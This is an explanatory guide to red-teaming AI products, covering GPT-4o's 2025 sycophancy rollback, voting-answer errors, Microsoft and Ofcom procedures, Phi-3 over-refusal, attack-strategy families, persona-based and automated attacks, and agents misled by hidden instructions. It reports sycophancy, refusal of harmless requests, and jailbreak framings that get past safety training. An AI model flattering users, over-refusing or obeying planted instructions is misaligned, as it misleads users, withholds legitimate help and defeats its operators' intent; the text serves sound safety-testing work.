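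OpenAI's experience in April 2025 shows that a large testing programme can miss flattery. The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April and finished the next day. By 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, behaviour the industry calls sycophancy. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, many of whom had begun to ask it for deeply personal advice.

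The cause was how OpenAI had trained the update. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI has the model write replies, scores them on several measures, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. These measures, which OpenAI calls reward signals, include whether a reply is correct, safe and popular with users. Their relative weights greatly affect how the model behaves.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest reply scores 9 for accuracy and 5 for popularity, and a flattering one scores 6 and 10. If accuracy counts for 80% of the total and popularity for 20%, the honest reply wins by 8.2 to 6.8. If the two count equally, the flattering reply wins by 8 to 7, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

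OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. The update also changed the model's memory of users and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

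Before release, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with other users'. Those who received the new model seemed to like it, which is unsurprising because OpenAI had trained it partly on users' approval, which the A/B test also measured. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of the truth could have done well in both the training and the A/B test.

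OpenAI also had experienced staff spend time talking to the model, which it informally called "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, while tests for invented facts and deception were used mainly to track progress.

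OpenAI relied on the good numbers and released the model despite the vague unease of some of its experts, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Late on the Sunday, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On the Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April. The company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, let more users test models before release, and offer a choice of default personalities. In a second post, on 2 May, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and take hands-on testing more seriously. It also committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when they couldn't be measured perfectly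 and the A/B results looked good.

Both posts are OpenAI's own account, and neither gives figures for how much more sycophantic the model had become or how many testers had doubts. Still, the account is easier to believe because it is not very flattering to the company. OpenAI's later decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over the model's honesty, is also what one would expect if it had kept the last of these promises.

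More attempts at jailbreaking would probably not have prevented the episode. The testers who felt that something was off had the right instinct, and they could have tested it. They could have given the old and new models the same bad plans, sometimes presented by an enthusiastic owner and sometimes by a neutral one, and counted how often each model approved. That might have taken a day or two, and it would have given the managers approval rates to weigh against the popularity scores.

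### Wrong answers about voting

During the 2026 US midterm elections, ordinary questions were enough to expose the harm. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes research that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned from the firm Dewey Digital. The researchers put voters' questions to seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search features. They took the questions word for word from Google's most popular autocomplete suggestions, and by late October had collected more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races.

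In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics, such as deadlines and procedures, were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Comparing the two figures helps a designer distinguish errors that might stop someone voting from those that probably wouldn't. The error rate was about 33% for Claude, 25% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT.

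The researchers also asked some questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. When they asked about voting in Spanish, 32% of attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A test that counted only false statements could make the Spanish version look safer, even though it left more voters without help. The States United Democracy Center found a related problem in ChatGPT and Google's AI that year, with both sending voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

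Anthropic was changing Claude while the research was under way. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported on 15 October that Claude would draw on a database of verified voting information from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit. Some of the October answers may date from before that change, so the month's error rate can't show whether the change worked. The need for voting information was growing quickly. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that more than 5% of US conversations in Claude's consumer app on Election Day were specifically about elections or voting, about ten times the share in the week the company had analysed earlier. Most of the users in these conversations wanted information, such as how to register.

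The voting test would not count as red-teaming under Sinha and colleagues' definition, because nobody played an adversary, but it would easily count under the broad wording of the US executive order.

The test is better described as a measurement. The researchers chose questions that voters ask and counted the wrong answers. A red team would have started from a wrong answer and looked for worse ones. It might have asked about the same deadline while posing as someone who had just moved to another county or was voting by post for the first time, and tried to find out whether the model was relying on rules from an earlier election. It would also have needed a way to get its findings to the people who could change the product. The nonprofit could publish its results and hope that the companies responded.

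Red-teaming can use plainly worded questions. It would have been product red-teaming if Anthropic's own staff had asked Claude the same autocomplete questions in September, focusing on states that had recently changed their rules because they expected Claude to get those wrong, and the designers had added the voting database as a result.

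## How a product team runs the exercise, step by step

Red-teaming a product requires little equipment. The main tool in Microsoft's guide for product teams, *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, is a shared spreadsheet. Most of the guide covers who should test what, and in which order.

### Choosing testers and dividing the work

The organiser first recruits some testers who think like attackers and have experience of security testing. Others should be ordinary users who had no part in developing the product, because they may run into harms that its developers would miss. The guide also recommends experts in the product's field. The pharmacy chain would want a pharmacist, who can recognise a dangerous answer that sounds sensible.

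The organiser then assigns each tester particular harms to look for. A security specialist might test for jailbreaks and ways to extract the system prompt, while the pharmacist covers drug interactions. This uses each tester's expertise and makes it less likely that everyone will pursue the same entertaining failure. Once the app has a working interface, the organiser can assign people to features instead, so that somebody checks the order history as well as the chat. Swapping assignments between rounds brings fresh ideas, but testers need time to learn each new subject.

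Testers also need written instructions that cover the purpose of the round, how to get access, how long to spend and whom to ask for help. The focus of the instructions affects what testers find. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* suggests giving each area of testing a starting question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For the pharmacy assistant, one answer might be wrong doses given to toddlers by parents in a hurry.

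### The model, the application and the mitigations

Testing can begin with the base model and whatever safety filters its supplier provides. Testers usually reach it through an API, a connection that lets software send prompts directly to the model. Testing at this stage shows the pharmacy chain which problems it would inherit, while it can still plan mitigations or rent a different model.

The testers then move to the application. Microsoft recommends using the real interface as much as possible because it is closest to what customers will use. A tester working through an API wouldn't notice, for example, that a phone screen hides the warning on the last line of a long answer. Reports should state how the testers accessed the product, so that someone can repeat the test in the real app if necessary.

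The guide also recommends testing both the model and the application with and without mitigations, to see what effect the mitigations have. If the assistant refuses a question about sedatives whether the filter is on or off, the filter made no difference to that refusal.

Each version has drawbacks. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, a model without safeguards reveals the underlying risks, but it is harder to use, and the findings may no longer apply once the developer adds safeguards. A released product gives the most accurate picture, but by then people are already using it.

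### From open-ended probing to a list of harms

In the first round, testers explore freely and write down anything that troubles them. If the organiser asked only for examples of specific harms, the team would learn little about harms it had not anticipated.

The organiser then turns the findings into a list of harms, each with a definition and examples, so that different testers can apply the same standard. In later rounds, testers use this list to check whether the known harms still occur and whether the mitigations work, and they add any new harms they find. The team can't pursue every harm at once, so it ranks them by severity and by where they are likely to arise.

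For each finding, the tester records four things:

- the input, so that someone else can try it again
- the output, because the next attempt may produce a different one
- the date, which helps show which version of the product the tester was using
- an identifier for the exchange, if there is one, so that an engineer can trace it

Microsoft warns against overwhelming testers by asking for more data than the team needs. A shared spreadsheet lets testers take ideas from one another and avoid duplicating work. OpenAI has its testers rate the risk of each finding and explain the rating, which would help whoever ranks the findings.

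After each round, the organiser sends a short report to the people who make decisions about the product. It lists the top issues, links to the raw data and outlines the next round so that they can redirect it before it starts. The report should also state that a striking example does not show how often the harm occurs.

Some findings don't fit any existing rule. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* relates this to fraud and impersonation, but also describes it as a poor experience, since the assistant should keep to its preset voices. OpenAI used the findings to develop mitigations and a test that detects when the model departs from those voices.

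### Why people test before anyone counts

Microsoft advises completing a first round by hand before starting systematic measurement, in which a team puts many questions to the product and counts the harmful answers. The manual round helps the team learn which harms to count. Suppose the pharmacy chain began with 5,000 automated questions about sedatives and children's doses, and every answer was fine. It still wouldn't know what the product tells customers who miss a dose, because nobody had thought to include that.

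OpenAI followed this order with its image generator DALL-E 3. Open-ended red-teaming exposed gaps, including misleading images and pictures of self-harm. The company then had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on the testers' prompts. A classifier checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused the forbidden ones or rewritten them sufficiently. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes a similar sequence, in which people probe by hand, software tries variations on their prompts, and automated measurement follows.

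A small group of people can miss failures too, and automated searches sometimes find ones that nobody imagined. But even the automated search by Perez and colleagues first needed a classifier that could recognise an offensive answer.

### Ofcom's four stages

Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) divides the work into planning, running the exercise, analysing the results and acting on them. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, published it as a discussion paper, not as formal guidance. Like Microsoft, Ofcom recommends a varied team, repeated rounds, and tests of both ordinary use and deliberate misuse.

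Ofcom and Microsoft differ on when to define the harm. Ofcom allows open-ended exercises, but its first recommendation is to define clearly what the team is looking for. In Microsoft's procedure, the team develops the definitions from the first round's findings. Ofcom's order suits a social media company that already has a legal duty to protect children from certain content. The pharmacy chain has a new kind of product and doesn't yet know what can go wrong, so Microsoft's order would suit it better.

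Ofcom also includes counting in red-teaming. The team calculates an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful result, and sets a threshold above which it considers the model unsafe. If 300 of 10,000 prompts produced harmful content, the rate would be 3%. Agreeing on the threshold in advance makes it harder for managers to explain away a bad result just before launch. Microsoft's guide treats counting as a separate task that red-teaming can't replace.

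The two approaches differ most at the end. Microsoft's guide stops at the report and the plan for the next round, while Ofcom makes acting on the results a separate stage. It tells firms to set aside time and money for repairs and to keep open the option of cancelling the release. Experts told Ofcom that firms may skip this stage because they are eager to launch. One also said that firms are less likely to fix a problem that appears only after more than 20 exchanges, because ordinary users rarely go on that long. Some of Bing's first users did, so a team should check whether the assumption holds for its own product.

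Ofcom illustrates the process with a fictional social media service, popular with children, that wants to add a chatbot. Twelve people test whether the chatbot produces content that promotes eating disorders. They write the first prompts by hand, then use a language model to expand them to 10,000. They find that the chatbot is most vulnerable to role-play prompts and produces distressing images more readily than distressing text. The service adds filters and delays the launch until they are in place.

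Ofcom estimates that the exercise takes 143 person-days, including 43 for planning before anyone enters a prompt. The estimate excludes repairs, and the example ends without a retest, even though Ofcom elsewhere recommends testing again after adding safeguards. The missing retest is a serious omission because a filter for eating disorders could treat a child's request for help as harmful content. Ofcom notes that classifiers can make a similar mistake with supportive advice about suicide.

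### One cycle on the pharmacy assistant

This example and its numbers are invented. In the open-ended round, a tester plays a tired carer and types, "Dad forgot his heart tablet this morning. Can he have two tonight?" The assistant says yes. The tester asks nine more times and gets the same advice two of those times. The pharmacist on the team is alarmed, because a double dose of some heart medicines is dangerous and the assistant never asked which one he takes.

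The organiser adds an entry to the list of harms:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | Unsafe advice about missed doses |
| Definition | The assistant approves an extra dose without establishing that it is safe for that medicine |
| Example | The carer's question and the answer "Yes, he can take both" |
| What doesn't count | Correctly repeating the leaflet's advice for a medicine the customer has named |
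| Who could be hurt | The patient, who may not be the customer |
| Severity | High |

In the guided round, testers ask about other missed medicines and repeat the questions in Polish. One tester asks what to do after taking a tablet twice by mistake. The organiser gives this case a separate entry because the assistant could fail to tell someone to get help.

The product team considers two fixes. In a day, an engineer could build a filter that replaces any reply about missed or extra doses with "I can't advise on doses." A designer proposes showing a button that connects the customer to a pharmacist when the customer asks about such doses. That would take three weeks and require pharmacists to be available. The launch date is approaching, so the team is tempted to choose the filter.

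The chain builds trial versions of both, and testers ask each version three questions 40 times. The table shows how many attempts ended acceptably. For the first question, that means the customer did not get approval for a double dose. For the other two, it means the customer promptly got correct advice or reached someone who could give it.

| Question | Original | Filter | Handover at 2 p.m. | Handover at 2 a.m. |
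|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can Dad take two heart tablets tonight? | 29 | 39 | 40 | 40 |
| I took my tablet twice by mistake. What now? | 33 | 4 | 38 | 0 |
| I missed a contraceptive pill yesterday. What should I do? | 31 | 2 | 39 | 0 |

The filter worked on the carer's question, but it also withheld warnings from customers who had already taken too much. It blocked correct advice about contraceptives too, since the leaflets for many pills tell people to take a missed one even if that means taking two in a day. The testers would have missed both problems if they had repeated only the carer's question.

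The handover worked in the afternoon, but at night the app put customers in a queue that opened at 8 a.m. The testers found this because they used the real app at 2 a.m., and they would have missed it if they had only tested the model through its API.

The chain chooses the handover and puts the emergency number and a night-time advice line above the queue. Then it tests again, because customers might overlook the numbers or give up when they see the queue.

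Research on mental-health chatbots gives some support for this choice. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how users and mental-health professionals experience refusals, looks for ways to maintain boundaries "without compounding distress or undermining pathways to care". The filter in this example maintains the boundary but doesn't direct the customer to any help. The developers of the therapy chatbot that Ren and colleagues describe had a similar policy during testing, arranging for a human counsellor to take over when a test user showed signs of serious distress.

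### Breaking and fixing Phi-3

Microsoft used repeated rounds of this kind in 2024 to make its Phi-3 models safer. These were small language models, one of them small enough to run on a phone. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) calls the process a "break-fix" cycle, with five stages:

1. Staff assembled training examples of safe behaviour, some of them based on the red team's feedback.
2. They trained the model on these examples, mixed with others about general quality.
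3. They ran benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, to choose versions worth probing.
4. An independent red team tried to get harmful content from those versions.
5. Staff used the benchmarks and the red team's findings to decide what the next round of training should address.

The company repeated this cycle several times, then tested versions of the models from before and after the process on prompts the red team had used. Harmful content fell by 75% on average. However, the red team's findings had also guided the training, so the models might do less well against unfamiliar attacks.

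Results in the same paper suggest that the repairs may have made the models more likely to refuse harmless requests. The XSTest benchmark contains 200 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 harmless ones that it should answer. The three Phi-3 models refused between 12% and 26% of the harmless prompts. Phi-2, an earlier model, refused only 0.4% of them, but it also refused only 1.5% of the harmful ones.

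Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests because the model may learn a broader lesson than its trainers intended. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests that contain the word "kill" may also refuse a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The comparison with Phi-2 can't prove that the break-fix cycle caused the extra refusals, since the models differed in other ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues, from Microsoft's red team, do accept the general point that mitigations may introduce new risks.

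The choice of testers may have made the problem harder to notice. The main Phi-3 tests used two characters, a "low-skilled adversary" who asked directly for harmful content and an "intermediate adversary" who used known jailbreaks. Neither would complain about a refusal, as someone with a harmless question would. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the red team for the next model spent two weeks playing average users as well as attackers, and found several risky behaviours that Microsoft addressed with more safety training.

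A model can refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. In 2024, Meta's Llama 3 refused slightly more of the harmful XSTest prompts than the medium-sized Phi-3 did, but it refused 2.4% of the harmless ones, while Phi-3 refused 12.4%. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and found almost no correlation between how often they complied with harmful instructions and how often they refused harmless ones. On average, the models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions. Among the safest models, though, the more cautious versions within a family tended to refuse more harmless instructions.

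Outright refusal of medical questions is now rare. In *HealMed* (2026), which put 400 questions to each model in each of nine languages, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, or about two of 3,600. The study counted a reply as a refusal only if it declined to answer and gave no useful information, so evasive answers could have been left out. The models were also tested without the filters a customer might add. A pharmacy chain using GPT-5.4 could still block half its customers' questions with a badly designed filter.

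### Who finds and who fixes

Microsoft's central red team only identifies risks. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that product teams have the resources to develop the mitigations. This division of work keeps the testers independent, because they have no mitigations of their own to defend, and leaves the mitigations to people who know how the product works.

Having the red team deliver its report and leave works well when the remedy is fairly clear. In one case, the red team found that an AI video service used an outdated component that let an attacker reach internal systems. The service updated the component and isolated it from the network. The pharmacy chain's problem, however, had two plausible remedies, and one would have harmed other customers. A red team that had already left couldn't have pointed this out.

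Even at Microsoft, the division doesn't apply to every product. According to its 2025 transparency report, the central team red-teams products designated as high risk, while the teams developing other products generally red-team their own work, subject to a review before launch. This is almost unavoidable given the number of products. In Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the central team reports just over 100 operations in 2025, while the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026.

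Several of the organisations that Ren and colleagues studied combined the roles. One interviewee planned attacks, carried them out, analysed the results and suggested improvements to the relevant departments. Combining them is cheaper and quicker, and the person who suggests the repair understands the failure. But it adds to the inertia that comes from working closely with developers, and testers may test a repair less rigorously if they proposed it themselves.

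Separate teams don't guarantee independence either. In one government project in the same study, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side. Testers in that position may find it hard to insist on an unwelcome finding.

Bullwinkel and colleagues see promise in "purple teaming", in which attack and defence continue side by side, because it may catch risks that mitigations introduce. For the pharmacy chain, a sensible compromise would be for testers and designers to choose the fix together, and for someone who didn't build it to retest it.

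Product teams can also repeat some tests without the red team. SecurityBrief Asia describes RAMPART, a Microsoft tool that turns red-team findings into repeatable tests. With such a test, the pharmacy chain could catch a later update that brought back the advice to take two heart tablets. The test would not have found the queue that opened at eight in the morning, because nobody knew to check for that until someone used the app at night.

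## Who does the probing, and what they are told to look for

A red team's findings depend heavily on who is in it and what the organiser has asked them to look for. Recognising the danger of two heart tablets required a pharmacist, while anyone using the app at night could have found the queue.

*The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) lists contracted experts, permanent employees, volunteers, crowdworkers and users among the people who do red-teaming. Non-disclosure agreements often prevent them from describing their work, which makes their working conditions hard to study.

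The table gives a rough comparison for the pharmacy assistant. Individual testers will differ.

| Who probes | Likely to find | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| In-house specialists | Jailbreaks, leaked orders, faults in how the parts of the app work together | Problems that come from assumptions they share with the designers |
| Subject experts | Wrong advice that sounds sensible | Questions that would never occur to a pharmacist |
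| Ordinary users | Confusing screens and dead ends | Wrong advice that sounds sensible |
| Members of the public at an event | Many different ways around a refusal | Failures that depend on a long conversation or a customer's own orders |
| Outside groups after launch | Harms the company overlooked or preferred not to look for | Causes inside the product, which they can't inspect |
| Software | Rare failures among thousands of variations | Harms for which nobody has written a scoring rule |

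Experts and ordinary users complement each other particularly well. A customer who is confidently told the wrong dose has no reason to report it, while a pharmacist may phrase questions too precisely to confuse the assistant. Outside groups have the most freedom to embarrass the company, as researchers did when they tested chatbots on voting questions, but they usually start after people have begun relying on the product.

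### Bringing in outsiders

Microsoft, which has a large red team, acknowledges in its July 2026 announcement *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that many of the most serious failures require specialist, multilingual or regional knowledge that "no single internal team can fully replicate". The company therefore set up the External Red Team Alliance, which funds research on AI safety and security at 18 university labs on six continents. The alliance also includes a network of specialists who can join red-teaming in areas that Microsoft's own staff may not fully cover, such as a particular language or type of attack.

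The gifts are small. Pistorius (2026) reports in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* that the University of Washington received $25,000 for a lab in its design and engineering department. NYU (2026) reports the same amount for its Alignment Research Group. If all 18 labs received that much, the total would be $450,000.

Microsoft attached no conditions to the money because it did not want to steer the research towards its product requirements. This helps keep the labs independent, but a lab might never test a Microsoft product or send its findings to anyone who could change one. The network of specialists is closer to product red-teaming. A pharmacy chain could get a similar benefit on a smaller scale by paying a Polish-speaking pharmacist for a few days.

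Public exercises bring in far more people. At DEF CON in August 2023, more than 2,000 people each spent 50 minutes at a laptop, earning points for making eight language models fail at set challenges. Such an event can expose the models to a wide variety of wording. But 50 minutes is much shorter than the two-hour conversations some people had with Bing, and a visitor collecting points will prefer failures that come quickly.

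The 2024 exercise at DEF CON was more open-ended. Nearly 500 people looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. They could win money by showing that the model's documentation needed to change, although changing it would not fix the model itself. Members of OLMo's safety programme judged the reports, so the findings reached people who could act on them.

For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events on behalf of the research institute Data & Society. They criticise such events for letting the public test only systems that companies have already built, and ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". The history they recount gives some reason to suspect the latter. From the mid-2000s, software companies released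 products faster and relied more on outsiders and users to report faults, which reduced the role of testing before launch.

The criticism is fair if public events are supposed to influence design. A participant can show that the pharmacy assistant recommends a dangerous dose, but has no chance to argue that it shouldn't discuss prescribed medicines at all. The chain could ask a dozen customers about that in an afternoon, before it rents a model. Singh and colleagues do see value in the events as public education, since participants learn how the models fail. That benefit doesn't depend on whether a company fixes anything.

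### What human testers try

Many people were attacking language models before there was an agreed name for the activity. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked models professionally or out of personal interest, and asked them to demonstrate while sharing their screens. Six called the activity "prompt engineering", four called it "red teaming", and others suggested scrying, alchemy and spellcasting.

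The researchers identified 35 techniques, which they grouped into 12 strategies. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, a summary of the research by a company that took part in it, sorts the strategies into five families:

- **Language:** the tester changes the form of the words but not their meaning, for example by putting a request into code.
- **Rhetoric:** the tester argues with the model or tries to manipulate it.
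- **Possible worlds:** the tester tries to shift the context in which the model interprets the request.
- **Fictionalizing:** the tester moves the conversation into a made-up world or set of conditions, as the customer did who wrapped a question about sedatives in a story.
- **Stratagems:** the tester changes the overall approach to dealing with the model.

Much of a tester's skill lies in adapting to the model's responses. When testers sense a refusal coming, they may back off or start a new chat with a slightly different approach. If the model seems close to complying, they keep making small changes to the request. NVIDIA considers a failure that follows a single short sentence more worrying than one that takes long, complicated manipulation. This distinction could help the pharmacy chain rank its findings, because customers are more likely to run into the first kind.

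A product team can use the five families as a checklist for misuse, but they are less useful for finding failures in ordinary use. One interviewee defined red-teaming as getting a model to do something its creators did not want, but the carer who asked about two heart tablets was using the assistant as its creators intended. To find more failures like that, a tester would do better to start from a list of customers' circumstances, such as being tired, embarrassed or unable to remember the name of a medicine.

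At least 24 of the 28 interviewees were men, and a different group might have used different methods. Inie and colleagues wanted to find out what people do, so they did not measure how common or effective each technique is. As a result, a team can't use the catalogue to decide which techniques to try first.

### Personas

A persona is an invented user profile. Designers have long used personas to keep a customer's circumstances in mind, and red-teamers can use them to vary their questions. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), Deng, Jha and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple added personas to RainbowPlus, a program in which a language model rewrites harmful requests to fit different types of risk and styles of attack. With the personas added, the model rewrote each request as a particular character might put it.

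Some characters were expert red-teamers with professional skills and motives, such as a political strategist and a historical revisionist. Others were regular users, such as a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor, whose profiles included family, religion and wealth. In some runs, GPT-4o generated the characters. It generated a new character for a request, scored the new and current characters from 0 to 1 on how well they suited the request, and kept the new one unless it scored lower.

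The researchers used up to 150 harmful requests and tested six models, all now old. GPT-4o also judged whether the replies were unsafe. The table gives averages across the six models. The diversity score is higher when the prompts have fewer words in common.

| Method | Attack success rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| With the historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
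| With the stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| With the yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| With generated experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| With generated regular users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

The historical revisionist succeeded most often, apparently because setting a request in an earlier era helped it get past the models' safety training. Generated experts balanced success and variety best, beating RainbowPlus alone on both. Deng and colleagues suggest that a character's motives make attacks more effective and that details of everyday life mainly make them more varied.

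The regular users weren't very ordinary, though, because every prompt began as a harmful request. In one example, the stay-at-home mother asked for arguments for keeping a gun at home despite legal restrictions. This method probably wouldn't produce the carer's innocent question. The pharmacy chain could adapt it by starting with questions customers actually ask. It could have software rewrite a question about a missed dose as a worried parent, a night-shift worker or someone who speaks little English might ask it, then count how often the advice was wrong.

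Deng and colleagues also built an interface in which people could write their own personas, and tried it with 11 practitioners. They spent about ten minutes rewriting prompts by hand, ten using the fixed categories and thirty using personas. The practitioners said the personas suggested directions they wouldn't have thought of. Those who edited the resulting prompts more tended to have more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas tended to have fewer (−0.68).

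This suggests that it is better to pursue a few promising prompts than to keep inventing characters, but the evidence is weak. The study had only eleven participants, and all of them used the personas last, after about 20 minutes of practice with the other methods. One participant thought most of the prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group. The researchers acknowledge that generated personas can be stereotypical, and recommend describing a person's situation instead of what a group is supposedly like. For high-stakes subjects, they want someone from the relevant community to review the persona or help write it. A persona of a Polish customer may help testers think of good questions, but the pharmacy chain can't use it to check whether the assistant's Polish makes sense.

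### What software can do

Microsoft's red team uses PyRIT, an open-source toolkit for automated red-teaming that the company developed. Its work has four basic steps, and the pharmacy chain could apply them to missed doses as follows:

1. **Generate:** the team supplies 200 questions about missed doses, or has a language model write them.
2. **Vary:** software produces ten versions of each question, with changes such as misspellings, translations or a made-up story.
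3. **Send:** it puts each version to the assistant five times, which gives 10,000 answers.
4. **Score:** a rule, a classifier or another model marks each answer as acceptable or harmful.

The software can also use the scores to choose its next questions. It can ask 10,000 questions in a night, more than any group of testers could type, so a failure that occurs once in a thousand attempts would probably show up. But the results depend on accurate scoring. If the scorer flagged every answer that mentioned taking two tablets, it would count correct advice about contraceptive pills as harmful.

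Other tools mainly repeat known attacks. NVIDIA stores such attacks in garak, an open-source tool that tests for more than 120 categories of vulnerability. Repeating them is a good way to avoid old mistakes, but a high score is much less informative than a low one, because developers can train a model to resist well-known prompts while leaving it open to new ones.

More recent red-teaming software targets agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and file storage. An agent's actions can cause harm in combination even if each one is permissible. In *X-AgentRed*, Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to email the week's report to the client contact listed in a shared document. The agent reads the document, looks up the contact, finds and exports the report, and sends it. If someone has tampered with one of the sources it relies on, the agent sends an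 internal report outside the company.

Jung and colleagues, who work at Meta, wanted to find such combinations without relying on a language model to think of them, since it might favour familiar ones. Their system works roughly like this:

1. A language model describes what each tool needs before it can run, what it changes and what harm it could contribute to.
2. The system links two tools if the first can supply something the second needs. Creating a document, for instance, makes it possible to share one.
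3. It picks a tool that could cause a particular harm and follows the links backwards to build a sequence of actions.
4. The language model turns the sequence into a scenario, with an innocent request and some condition that could make it go wrong, such as a hidden instruction.
5. The agent under test tries to carry out the request, and two other models judge the result.
6. If harm occurred, the system swaps some of the tools to look for related failures. If a missing requirement blocked the agent, it revises the earlier steps and tries again.

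The researchers used X-AgentRed to test four agents in a simulation with 30 services and 914 tools. They ran 250 scenarios per agent, and 192 of the 1,000 (19.2%) ended in harm. The rate ranged from 7.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 31.6% for GLM-5.2. Two earlier methods averaged 10.5% and 2.7%. X-AgentRed also searched more widely, with agents using an average of 41.5% of the available tools, compared with 13.9% and 23.7% for the earlier methods.

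The system designed every scenario to produce harm, so these figures don't mean that one in five innocent requests goes wrong. The figures also depend on how disagreements between the judges were handled. Jung and colleagues counted a scenario as harmful only if both judges said it was. Accepting either judge's verdict would have raised the rates by 15 to 30 percentage points.

The pharmacy assistant cannot place orders, so most of this would not apply to it yet. If the chain let it send messages, testers would have to consider what happens when a customer asks it to send a list of medicines to "my carer" and the address book still lists a former carer.

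People still have to decide what counts as harm, check the scoring and notice problems nobody has listed. Some of the red-teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed distrusted automated tools. Jung and colleagues read all 192 harmful cases themselves to check that their system hadn't simply learned to exploit the judges. The chain should likewise have a pharmacist read a sample of the answers, including some the software marked as safe.

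### What the work costs testers

Red-teamers often have to help create the harmful material they read. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares them with content moderators, who review disturbing posts for social media companies. Both groups see distressing material repeatedly, but red-teamers also play roles and coax the model into producing it. When they succeed, they record what they saw and how harmful it could be, then start again.

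*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found few studies of red-teamers and drew partly on research about other people who face traumatic material, including moderators, journalists and emergency workers. Prolonged exposure may give these people lasting symptoms and change their beliefs. Red-teamers may be at similar risk, although how much they see, and for how long, varies widely between jobs.

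*AURA* (2024), a study of people who work with harmful content for AI companies and other organisations, provides some direct evidence. Participants described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant watchfulness long after the exposure. Some also experienced moral injury, the distress of having acted against one's own values. The study found that the better people were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about what they had made it produce. One participant found it reassuring to work from ready-made prompts because "I didn't come up with this."

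*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* lists simple ways organisers can help testers, including content warnings, breaks, monitoring their moods, and letting them opt out or choose topics they can tolerate. In *AURA*, people with longer unbroken exposure found blurring content or blocking out faces more useful. That may help someone testing an image generator, but it won't do much for the tester who plays a suicidal customer asking the pharmacy assistant about overdoses. The chain should ask for volunteers for that role and have someone ready to take over.

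Personas might also give testers some protection. Ten of the 11 practitioners in Deng and colleagues' study wrote a persona based on themselves, and those writing in the first person were more reluctant to push a conversation towards harmful content. One said that writing "I" felt too close: "I kept pulling back." A fictional character gave them more distance. The researchers point out that this distance may also make the prompts less like what real users would write. The pharmacy chain might therefore use fictional characters to test disturbing misuse and testers' own experience to test everyday questions.

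Automation reduces the work of writing attacks more reliably than it reduces people's exposure to harmful content. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), software wrote all the attacks, but the researchers still had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they checked the results.

### How the instructions affect the findings

Feffer and colleagues ran an experiment on the instructions an organiser gives to a red team. They suspected that red-teaming is subject to something like the framing effect, which psychologists have shown can lead people to respond differently to the same problem when it is worded differently.

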